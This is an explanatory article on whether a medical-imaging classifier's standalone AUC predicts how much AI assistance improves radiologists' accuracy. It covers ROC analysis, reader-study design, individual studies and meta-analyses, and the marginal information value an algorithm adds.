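# Whether a classifier's standalone AUC predicts how much AI assistance improves human readers

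## What AUC measures and what a reader study measures

Radiology software that looks for disease typically gives each image a score for how suspicious it is. Developers usually rate such an algorithm by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the scores rank diseased patients above healthy ones. In most clinics, a radiologist makes the diagnosis after looking at both the image and the score. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which seeing an algorithm's output did not improve radiologists' performance on average, even though the algorithm ranked cases better than most of the participating radiologists did.

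The two halves of that result were measured differently. Researchers can compute an algorithm's standalone AUC by running it on a set of images with known diagnoses, but to measure its effect on radiologists they need an experiment in which radiologists take part.

### From scores to AUC

Suppose an algorithm scores seven patients. Three have the disease, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Four are healthy, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To turn scores into decisions someone has to pick a threshold, and the algorithm then flags every patient who scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that it flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it leaves unflagged. Moving the threshold down the list gives these pairs:

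| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1/3 | 4/4 |
| 0.65 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.35 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.25 | 3/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.15 | 3/3 | 1/4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point.

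Plotting the whole ROC curve helps separate a reader's skill from their choice of threshold, even though a clinic will use only one point. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006) illustrates this with two equally skilled radiologists who read mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality, and the other waits for a clearer sign. The first finds more cancers but also orders more biopsies that turn out negative, so she has higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the second, although they differ only in threshold. A study that looked only at sensitivity could make the first radiologist appear more skilled. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that human thresholds vary with the reader, how common the disease is, and the costs and benefits the reader has in mind.

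AUC condenses the curve into one number. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. The seven patients form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient at 0.9 scores higher than all four healthy patients, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three. So 10 of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Calculating the area gives the same answer: the curve has a height of 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1 ≈ 0.83.

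A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all seven scores by ten leaves the AUC at 0.83, although a patient who scored 0.9 now scores 0.09. AUC therefore does not measure calibration (whether a stated 90% risk matches an actual risk of 90%) or show which threshold the clinic should use.

### The normal model

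For larger groups of patients, it helps to model how the scores are distributed. In the simplest model, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and diseased patients' scores follow another with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime").

The AUC follows quickly. Draw one diseased and one healthy patient at random and subtract the healthy score from the diseased one. In units of the common standard deviation, the difference has a mean of d'. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2. The algorithm has ordered the pair correctly whenever the difference is positive, and the probability of that is

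AUC = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A d' of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5. A d' of 1 gives 0.76, a d' of 2 gives 0.92 and a d' of 3 gives 0.98.

Under the model, suppose the two mammogram readers both have a d' of 1.64, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.88. The cautious reader has a sensitivity of 50% at 95% specificity, while the aggressive reader has a sensitivity of 79% at 80% specificity. It would be hard to tell from these figures alone that the two are equally skilled.

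It also shows that AUC is compressed near the top of its scale. Raising AUC from 0.75 to 0.80 takes an extra 0.24 of d', while raising it from 0.93 to 0.98 takes an extra 0.82, more than three times as much. Two studies can therefore report the same AUC improvement of 0.05 when the gains in d' are rather different.

Without the simplifying assumption of equal spread, the review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives the formula as AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)), where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the diseased group and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the healthy group. In practice, the results of diseased patients usually vary more, according to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating reader studies. This is as one would expect, since disease ranges from obvious to barely visible. If the diseased group's standard deviation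 is 1.5 times the healthy group's, a separation of two healthy standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 when the spreads are equal.

Metz points out that, because only ranks matter, the normality assumption allows scores with any distribution, as long as some order-preserving rescaling would make both groups roughly normal. Metz also reports that the model fits reliable data well in a wide range of applications, but can produce badly shaped curves when there are few cases or the ratings fall into only a handful of categories.

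### How a reader study works

In this literature, a reader is the person who interprets the image and makes the decision. In a reader study, also called a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret the same set of cases with and without the algorithm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wants to see a reader study when a clinician has to interpret an algorithm's output, as FDA scientists Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. The study measures the reader gain, which is assisted performance minus unaided performance on the same measure and can be negative.

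Readers in a study score each case so that researchers can calculate an AUC for them. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Fifty-one of the patients had disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs of one patient with disease and one without. The reader rated the patient with disease as more abnormal in 2,487 pairs and gave both patients the same rating in another 310. Ties earn half credit, so the AUC is 2,642/2,958, or 0.89. Its standard error was 0.03, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.06 either way. The gain from AI assistance may be 0.05 or less, which is why researchers like to compare the same readers with and without AI on the same cases.

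Modern studies tend to use finer scales. The FDA's guidance for makers of detection software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), mentions 7-point and 100-point scales. It also recommends basing sensitivity and specificity on an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and suggests that readers make this decision immediately before giving their rating.

Readers' ratings can produce a misleading AUC. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) re-examined a study in which ten radiologists searched CT scans of the colon for polyps in 107 patients, with and without computer assistance. The radiologists had instructions to rate doubtful spots too, on a 100-point scale, but they mostly rated only what they believed to be polyps. The data manager or the statistician gave every other patient a zero. With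 so many zeros, most of the curve drawn by the fitting software was guesswork. For one unaided reader, counting pairs gave an AUC of 0.74, while two standard fitting methods gave 0.92 and 0.95 from the same ratings. For another, raising the ratings of two false alarms from 40 and 50 to 70 increased the fitted AUC from 0.84 to 0.96, even though a higher score for a healthy patient cannot raise an AUC calculated by counting pairs.

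Whether a reader appeared to improve with assistance could depend on the measure. Of the five radiologists Mallett and colleagues chose as examples, two gained 21 and 22 percentage points of sensitivity with assistance and lost 15 and 11 points of specificity, and their AUC fell. A third gained no sensitivity but had one of the largest rises in AUC. Mallett and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and specificity are more trustworthy than AUC for such detection tasks. Their argument is strongest when readers look for something that may be absent, and weaker when every image shows a lesion and readers only have to judge how malignant it looks, because a graded rating suits that judgment.

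The next choice is the order of reading. In a crossover design, each reader sees every case twice, in separate sessions. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a study in the United States and Japan, had each reader interpret half the cases with the algorithm and half without, then read the same cases a month later with the conditions swapped. Readers rated the suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100 each time. The wait, or washout, gives readers time to forget the images, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, an experiment with three radiologists and 180 chest radiographs, set a minimum of two weeks. All three radiologists also did the assisted session first, so whatever they remembered or learned from it could only affect the unaided readings. Splitting the cases in half, as the lung study did, avoids this one-sided effect.

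Crossover suits concurrent reading, in which the algorithm's output is available from the start. In sequential reading, the reader records a judgement without help, sees the output immediately afterwards, and may revise. This takes one session instead of two and mirrors the use of an algorithm as a second reader. But the assisted judgement always comes second, so the study cannot separate the effect of the algorithm's output from the effect of looking at the image again. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021), a randomized crossover study of chest radiographs, names reading order and recall as possible biases in the earlier sequential studies. A third option is to show the output first, as in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers were instructed to examine the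 algorithm's marks before the original images. There is no reason to expect the same gain from readers who start with the algorithm's answer as from readers who have already committed to their own.

The readings in a reader study are correlated, which affects how far its results generalize. In the chest radiograph study, six readers each read 114 abnormal images, and the paper reports sensitivity out of 684 readings. But a faint nodule is faint for all six readers, and a reader who tends to overcall will do so on many images. An analysis that treats the 684 readings as 684 separate patients will overstate the certainty of the results.

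Metz asks what would change if another laboratory repeated the experiment with different radiologists and different patients. A statistical test that allows only for variation among readers supports a conclusion about radiologists in general, but only on the images studied, while one that allows only for variation among cases supports a conclusion about cases in general, but only for the radiologists studied. MRMC analysis treats both readers and cases as random samples from larger populations, so the uncertainty it reports covers a new sample of each. The samples must also be representative, which no formula can guarantee. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled seven studies of lung nodule detection and warned that their confidence intervals were probably too narrow, because none of the seven had published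 the reader-by-case data that a proper analysis needs.

A fully crossed design, in which every reader reads every case, is the most informative and gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases, but it takes a lot of work. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, on prostate MRI, instead divided 480 cases among 16 readers, 30 each. Each reader read the same 30 cases with and without the software, four weeks apart, so the comparison remains fair. But because each case had only one reader, there is no way to tell whether a case was misread because the image was hard or because the reader was weak.

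Most of these studies are done in laboratory-like conditions. Petrick and colleagues note that readers often see the image without the patient's history or earlier scans, and that the case set is often enriched, meaning that disease is far more common in it than in practice. Enrichment by itself doesn't change an algorithm's AUC, or its sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, but readers may read differently when they know that many of the cases are cancers.

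### Reader gain and complementarity

"The AI improved on the radiologists" can mean several things. It may mean that the algorithm alone beat the unaided readers. It may mean that the readers did better with the algorithm than without it, which is reader gain. Or it may mean that the assisted readers beat both the unaided readers and the algorithm alone, which is complementarity. The chest radiograph study reports all the numbers needed to tell these apart:

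| Comparison | AUCs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm against unaided readers | 0.98 and 0.93 | +0.05 |
| Assisted against unaided readers (reader gain) | 0.98 and 0.93 | +0.05 |
| Assisted readers against the better of the two (complementarity) | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.00 |

The algorithm outperformed the readers, the readers improved with its help, and there was no sign of complementarity. On a second measure, which also accounts for whether the reader marked the right place, the assisted readers scored 0.95 and the algorithm alone scored 0.96. The average AUC would have looked the same if the readers had copied the algorithm's answers. The software made the six readers better and faster at their job, but these results leave open whether the readers contributed anything beyond the algorithm's answers.

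An algorithm can also have a lower AUC than the readers and still produce complementarity, where assisted readers outperform both the algorithm alone and unaided readers. Suppose an algorithm has an AUC of 0.85, and readers have an AUC of 0.90 alone and 0.92 with its help. This could happen if the algorithm were good at the cases the readers find hard. Complementarity always includes a reader gain, but readers can improve without reaching complementarity. Whether the algorithm outperforms unaided readers does not determine whether either one occurs.

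In an earlier abstract of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues raised the possibility of complementarity, writing that humans with AI predictions "could outperform both human-alone or AI-alone". Their radiologists on average did not even show a reader gain. Complementarity matters in practice if the algorithm could be allowed to decide alone, because an assisted reader who merely matches it then adds expense without improving on its answer. If a radiologist has to make the final call regardless, patients benefit from a reader gain even when the assisted reader does not outperform the algorithm.

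## Standalone accuracy and reader gain side by side in published studies

The most direct way to find out whether a better algorithm helps readers more is to give similar readers the same images and change the algorithm. Few researchers have done this. Most reader studies test a single algorithm, so relating standalone AUC to reader gain requires comparing studies that also differ in diseases, patients and readers.

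### Experiments that change the algorithm

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, gave two groups of readers different algorithms and kept almost everything else the same. At Seoul National University Hospital, 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents first looked for lung cancer on 120 chest radiographs, half of them from patients with the disease. The researchers then split the readers into two groups that had done equally well, and everyone read the radiographs again with an algorithm's help. One group used an accurate algorithm. The other used a version trained on only a tenth of the data, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023). The readers did not know there were two versions.

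Readers' AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the strong version and stayed at 0.75 with the weak one. The area under the free-response ROC curve, which gives credit for a cancer only if the reader marks the right spot, rose from 0.71 to 0.79 with the strong version and from 0.70 to 0.72 with the weak one.

The assisted session always came second, so practice could have raised the scores. But the readers with the weak version had the same practice and their AUC did not change, so the algorithm is the most likely reason for the other group's gain.

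The abstract gives no standalone AUC for either version. RSNA does give the share of radiographs that each version got right, by how hard the radiograph was to read:

| Difficulty | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 85% | 45% |
| High | 39% | 28% |

The confidence intervals around these percentages are consistent with groups of 82, 20 and 18 radiographs. If those sizes are right, the strong version was correct on 106 of the 120 radiographs (88%) and the weak version on 92 (77%). Eight of the 14 extra correct answers were on radiographs of intermediate difficulty. The same calculation for individual cancers gives 49 of 63 (78%) for the strong version and 36 of 63 (57%) for the weak one.

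Chang Min Park, who led the study, concluded that AI helps radiologists only when it performs at least as well as they do. The experiment doesn't quite support this. Without AI, readers in the strong group found 53% of the cancers, slightly fewer than the weak version found by itself. The weak version was therefore roughly as good as the readers at finding cancer but still did not help them, and the researchers did not test an algorithm that was clearly worse.

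Readers also followed the strong version more often, changing their original reading to match its suggestion in 224 of 334 cases (67%), compared with 229 of 386 (59%) for the weak version. Park attributes this to trust, but a correct suggestion may also be easier to accept once the reader looks at the image again. Either way, improving the algorithm seems to have changed the readers' behaviour as well as the advice they received.

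Within one family of algorithms and on one set of images, the more accurate version helped readers more. This is the best evidence that standalone accuracy predicts reader gain.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, a medical news report, describes a less encouraging 2026 experiment by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists, with one to six years of experience, read the chest radiographs of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial tools. They waited two weeks between sessions and saw the cases in random order. They looked for five kinds of abnormality, including nodules, collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs.

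None of the four tools consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and fluid, several combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because the radiologist reported more false positives. But with the tools, three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

Tools sold for the same job can differ considerably in standalone accuracy. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* describes a 2026 comparison of seven devices on 5,235 chest radiographs from a single British centre. The devices differed enough in sensitivity and specificity to matter to patients. If the four tools in Munich differed as much, even the best one did not reliably help. But EMJ gives no standalone AUCs, so we cannot check whether the better tools at least did less harm.

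Differences in the patients may explain part of the contrast with the Seoul study. Half of the Seoul radiographs showed cancer, so a sensitive algorithm had many chances to catch cancers that readers had missed. Consecutive patients probably include far more people without any given abnormality, each of whom could produce a false alarm.

The widest gap in accuracy comes from an experiment with large language models. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes work by Jiyoung Song and colleagues (2026), again at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. GPT-5, given clinical data and a radiologist's written description of the images, diagnosed 76% of cases correctly, while GPT-4o, given the clinical data and the images themselves, diagnosed 27%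 correctly.

These are accuracies rather than AUCs because the models named one diagnosis out of many instead of scoring every patient for the same disease. The published results cover how readers handled individual suggestions, not how much they gained in each setup. Readers handled suggestions better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). A well-argued explanation made readers more likely to accept a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong.

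Even a larger gain with GPT-5 would have been hard to interpret. The two setups differed in both the model and the information it received, so the 49-point gap does not isolate the effect of either. The stronger setup also relied on key findings that a radiologist had written down after looking at the images, so readers who took its advice were partly getting a second human opinion.

### Large gains, small gains and none

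Other studies tested one algorithm each, and their results do not line up neatly with standalone AUC.

An algorithm with one of the highest standalone AUCs did not raise readers' average AUC. The algorithm in *Opportunistic Screening for Acute Vertebral Fractures* (Kim, Yoon and Cha, 2024) detects recent spinal fractures on CT scans of the chest or abdomen, with a standalone AUC of 0.989. Three radiologists averaged an AUC of 0.972 without it and 0.970 with it, and two of the three had a lower AUC with assistance. The resident among them classified more images correctly with assistance, 98.2% compared with 92.8%, even though that reader's AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.987. The test used images from only 36 patients.

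Lack of room to improve may explain this result, since even perfect reading would have raised the readers' average AUC by only 0.028. But readers with a high unaided AUC can still gain. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), all six readers improved with assistance, including one whose AUC rose from 0.931 to 0.974. Lack of room also doesn't explain why Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists failed to improve on average, since the algorithm ranked cases better than most of them did.

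The largest gain was in fetal ultrasound. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 US physicians to look for abnormalities on 750 still images, a third of them abnormal. With AI assistance, the physicians' AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.909, their sensitivity from 54.2% to 88.5%, and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. The paper reports no standalone AUC from this set of images, but the software disagreed with the expert reference in 12% of cases.

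Some of that gain may have little to do with the software's accuracy. The study counted only eight findings, such as a missing corpus callosum or an abnormally large stomach, and the researchers did not tell the physicians which findings the software covered. In the assisted session, however, the screen listed the findings relevant to each view along with the software's result for each, so readers also had a checklist. A control session that showed the checklist without the results would have separated the two effects.

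An algorithm can also help readers a lot even when its specificity looks poor. Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, had five readers look for small or very recent strokes on MRI scans from 250 patients. The algorithm flagged 94.1% of the patients with stroke, but also half of those without. With its help, the readers' average AUC rose from 0.848 to 0.927, with individual gains of 0.04 to 0.16. Their sensitivity rose by 16 percentage points while their specificity fell by about 5, so they must have dismissed most of the algorithm's false alarms.

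This study does not report the standalone AUC either, but the equal-spread normal model gives a rough estimate. A specificity of 50% puts the threshold at the mean score of the healthy patients, and a sensitivity of 94.1% puts it 1.56 standard deviations below the mean score of the patients with stroke. So d' is 1.56, and AUC = Φ(1.56/√2) ≈ 0.87. The model's fit cannot be checked from one operating point, and the true AUC could be several hundredths away. If the estimate is about right, the algorithm ranked patients only slightly better than the unaided readers did, and the assisted readers outperformed both.

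In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, the same algorithm had an AUC of 0.75 on the American cases and 0.88 on the Japanese ones. Unaided radiologists averaged 0.70 in the United States and 0.93 in Japan, so the algorithm outperformed them only in the United States. AI assistance raised the radiologists' average AUC by 0.023 in both countries.

The two gains differ more than they appear to, because AUC is compressed near the top of its scale. An increase of 0.023 from 0.93 takes about three times as much extra d' as the same increase from 0.70. However, the Japanese study included only 17 patients with cancer, and its gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18, against 0.02 for the American study). The Japanese readers may have benefited more than the American readers, even though their algorithm was less accurate than they were, or they may not have benefited at all.

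In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* (Ajmera, Onkar and colleagues, 2023), an accurate algorithm improved readers' performance, as most people would probably expect. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.912 on 4,476 chest radiographs, and three readers' AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.879 when they used it. This closed about half of the gap between the readers and the algorithm, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

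Readers do not always improve on the measure where the algorithm outperforms them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, studied a bowel emergency in young children in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. On abdominal radiographs from 158 children, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 81.7%, compared with 49.7% for three unaided radiologists. With the algorithm's help, the radiologists' sensitivity did not improve (47.6%), but they became better at ruling the disease out, and their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%.

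The paper also reports an overall AUC that rose from 0.640 to 0.792, a gain of 0.152. Each of the three radiologists gained less than that individually, with gains of 0.147, 0.043 and 0.017, an average of 0.069. Each radiologist's AUC equals the mean of their sensitivity and specificity, as it must when a reader answers only yes or no. The overall figure probably comes from combining the three answers for each child into a finer score, in which case it describes a panel of three radiologists. The average of the individual gains is a better guide to what one radiologist could expect.

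### The studies in one table

The table below lists these studies and the six-reader chest radiograph study, *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings*, by size of gain. The AUCs for intussusception and vertebral fracture are averages across individual readers.

| Task | Algorithm alone | Unaided AUC | Assisted AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | AUC missing (wrong in 12% of cases) | 0.689 | 0.909 | +0.219 |
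| Stroke MRI | AUC missing (sensitivity 94.1%, specificity 50.0%) | 0.848 | 0.927 | +0.079 |
| Childhood intussusception | 0.862 | 0.634 | 0.703 | +0.069 |
| Chest radiographs, six readers | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | +0.05 |
| Lung cancer radiographs, strong version | AUC missing (about 88% correct) | 0.77 | 0.82 | +0.05 |
| Chest radiographs, three readers | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.879 | +0.037 |
| Lung screening CT, United States | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.023 |
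| Lung screening CT, Japan | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | +0.023 |
| Lung cancer radiographs, weak version | AUC missing (about 77% correct) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Vertebral fracture CT | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.970 | −0.003 |

Across the six rows that have a standalone AUC, its correlation with the gain is about −0.1, so there is no visible relationship. The gap between the algorithm and the unaided readers correlates with the gain much more strongly, at about 0.75. This makes intuitive sense, since an algorithm that is much more accurate than its readers can help them more.

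However, the correlation of 0.75 comes from only six rows. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and the correlation falls to 0.4 when the intussusception study is left out.

### What the meta-analyses find

Meta-analyses, which cover many more studies, generally find that AI assistance helps readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 reader studies and pooled 23. Average sensitivity was 0.67 without AI and 0.79 with it, and average specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it.

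Zhao and colleagues describe the overall difference as not statistically significant. This may understate the evidence for a difference, because the same readers usually read the same cases with and without AI, and comparing two separately pooled averages ignores this pairing. Only two of the 34 studies published confidence intervals for the difference. However, Zhao and colleagues had some concern about bias in half of the studies, mostly over the order in which readers did the two readings.

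For lung nodules on CT, Singh and colleagues found that assisted readers had 1.39 times the sensitivity of unaided readers (95% interval 1.08 to 1.79). Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more with assistance. Results varied widely between studies, and chance could account for only about 5% of that variation.

*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung cancer screening, puts the algorithm's own performance next to that of the readers:

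| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 58–100% | 62–82% |
| Assisted radiologists | 71–99% | 74–97% |
| Unaided radiologists | 43–94% | 63–97% |

These ranges span different studies, so they cannot show what happened to any particular group of readers. But they are consistent with radiologists accepting some of an algorithm's extra detections and rejecting some of its false alarms.

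None of these reviews tests whether algorithms with a higher AUC produce larger gains. Zhao and colleagues group their studies by type of scan and readers' experience, while Singh and colleagues group theirs by reading order, nodule size and readers' experience. There appears to be no published meta-regression that fits reader gain against standalone AUC across studies.

The closest comparison is a meta-analysis that extends well beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, in units of standard deviation. On average, the combination beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23, so in the terms used for radiologists there was a gain but no complementarity.

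The results depended heavily on which partner was better alone. When the humans were better, the combination beat both partners, by 0.46, which is complementarity. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI, but its gain over humans alone was larger than average, at 0.74. The readers in the study by Ajmera and colleagues fit this pattern, since they improved but stayed below the algorithm.

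Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that separates the AI's own accuracy from its accuracy relative to the humans. Participants classified different kinds of material with the same interface and with an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points |
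| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points |

AI with 73% accuracy raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points in one task and 9 in the other. People using AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone only in the bird classification task. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These averages also depend on how researchers set up their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in that meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, the human–AI combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 on average, compared with a shortfall of 0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference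 is tentative, and no experiment had varied feedback directly, but it suggests that the same algorithm could produce different gains depending on whether people can learn when it is right.

In some medical studies, the same algorithm, with the same standalone AUC, also helps some readers more than others. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a 2021 review of chest imaging, cites a lung nodule experiment by Awai and colleagues in which residents' AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.901 with assistance, while fully qualified radiologists did not improve significantly.

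### Why comparisons across studies can mislead

The gap between the algorithm's AUC and the unaided readers' AUC appears to predict reader gain much better than standalone AUC does, partly because the gap and the gain are both calculated by subtracting the unaided readers' AUC. If A is the algorithm's AUC, U the unaided readers' and W the assisted readers', the gap is A − U and the gain is W − U, so anything that lowers U raises both.

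Suppose A, U and W varied independently across studies, each with variance σ². The covariance between W − U and A − U would be σ², because both differences subtract U, and each difference would have a variance of 2σ². Their correlation would therefore be σ²/(2σ²) = 0.5, even though the algorithm had no effect on the readers.

In real studies, unaided and assisted scores come from the same readers and tend to move together, but measurement error still has the same effect. Suppose an algorithm has an AUC of 0.90, and its readers' true AUCs are 0.85 unaided and 0.88 assisted. The true gap between the algorithm and the unaided readers is 0.05, and the true gain from assistance is 0.03. If the readers by chance score only 0.83 in the unaided session, the measured gap rises to 0.07 and the measured gain to 0.05. Over many studies, such errors create a correlation between gap and gain. Using the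 same images in both sessions reduces this error, but a reader may still rate the same image differently on different days.

The same problem affects the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people gain more when the AI is better than they are. Experiments in which the humans did unusually badly alone are more likely both to be grouped with those where the AI was ahead and to show a large gain. A cleaner test would have readers do two unaided sessions, one for calculating the gap between them and the AI and the other for calculating their gain.

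Differences in cases and readers also make the studies hard to compare. An algorithm's AUC can change from one hospital to the next, as the American and Japanese lung screening results show. Researchers in that study deliberately chose difficult cases, which probably lowered both the algorithm's and the readers' scores. The vertebral fracture and intussusception algorithms have AUCs of 0.989 and 0.862, but the difference reflects how visible the two conditions are as much as the quality of the software.

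Publication is also selective. The fetal ultrasound, stroke, lung screening and three-reader chest radiograph studies all include authors who worked for the algorithm's developer, and a company has little reason to publicize a product that fails to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in their collection, but it covers many fields and includes only papers that reported all three kinds of performance.

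Developers are unlikely to run a reader study for an algorithm that performs badly alone, so selection also happens before a study begins. Five of the six standalone AUCs in the table are 0.86 or higher, and this narrow range makes it hard to see a relationship even if there is one. An algorithm with an AUC of 0.5 can't help anyone, so AUC must matter over some part of the range above 0.5. A higher AUC might make the most difference between 0.5 and 0.75, but the table provides little evidence about algorithms in that range.

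For these reasons, the Seoul experiment deserves more weight than the correlation of −0.1. But it compared only two versions of one algorithm, one of them deliberately weakened. Hospitals usually choose between products from different companies, which may be good at different cases. The Munich design is better for studying that choice because the same five radiologists read the same patients with each of four tools. Researchers could compare the gains from its 20 pairings of radiologist and tool with each tool's standalone AUC on those 1,200 patients, although they would have only four AUCs to work with.

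## How much the algorithm can add to what the reader already sees

Even a reader who used an algorithm's output perfectly would gain only from information she didn't already have. An algorithm that finds the same cancers as the radiologist, and misses the same ones, can't help her much, no matter how high its AUC is.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) compare two models that are both 90% accurate. Suppose a clinician gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A model that errs on the same 100 cases cannot correct any of them, while one that errs on a different 100 could correct them all, provided the clinician could tell which of them was right in the 200 cases where they disagreed.

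### Marginal value

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define what an algorithm adds in terms of the cost of wrong decisions. The value of a piece of information S, written v(S), is how much it lowers the expected cost when someone uses it as well as possible, compared with knowing nothing and always making the same decision. Let A be the algorithm's output and H everything the reader already knows about the patient. The marginal value of the output is then

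v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H),

the value of having both minus the value of what the reader had anyway. Testing an algorithm alone gives evidence about v(A), which is a different quantity. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(A|H) to v(A) can be any non-negative number.

The ratio is close to zero when an expert has already used all the evidence that the algorithm summarizes, such as an X-ray they have both read. The algorithm's output could still be very useful to a junior doctor who can't read the X-ray well. The ratio would be 0.1 for a reader who already knows what the algorithm will answer in 90% of cases and has no idea what it will answer in the rest.

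At the other extreme, suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000. The reader and the algorithm each flag 70% of patients with the disease and 1% of those without it, and their errors are independent. If only one of them is available, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, neither flag justifies it alone, so v(A) and v(H) are both zero, but treating patients flagged by both would reach about half of those with the disease.

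This second example depends on treatment requiring a high probability of disease. Screening programmes recall women for more tests at much lower probabilities, so one flag is often enough for a recall and there is less room for this kind of synergy.

The proof shows what can happen but not how typical it is, so Amin and colleagues also model the reader and the algorithm as drawing on a common pool of small clues. The overlap is the share of the algorithm's clues that the reader already has. For a perfect user, the algorithm's marginal value rises with its accuracy and falls with the overlap and the reader's own expertise.

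Overlap between the reader's evidence and the algorithm's reduces the algorithm's benefit by more than the fraction they share. Suppose each has 100 equally informative clues and they share 50. The algorithm has 50 clues the reader lacks, but its output helps the reader only as much as 33 new clues would, because it combines shared and new evidence into one number. If they share 80 clues, the algorithm's 20 new ones help only as much as 11 would.

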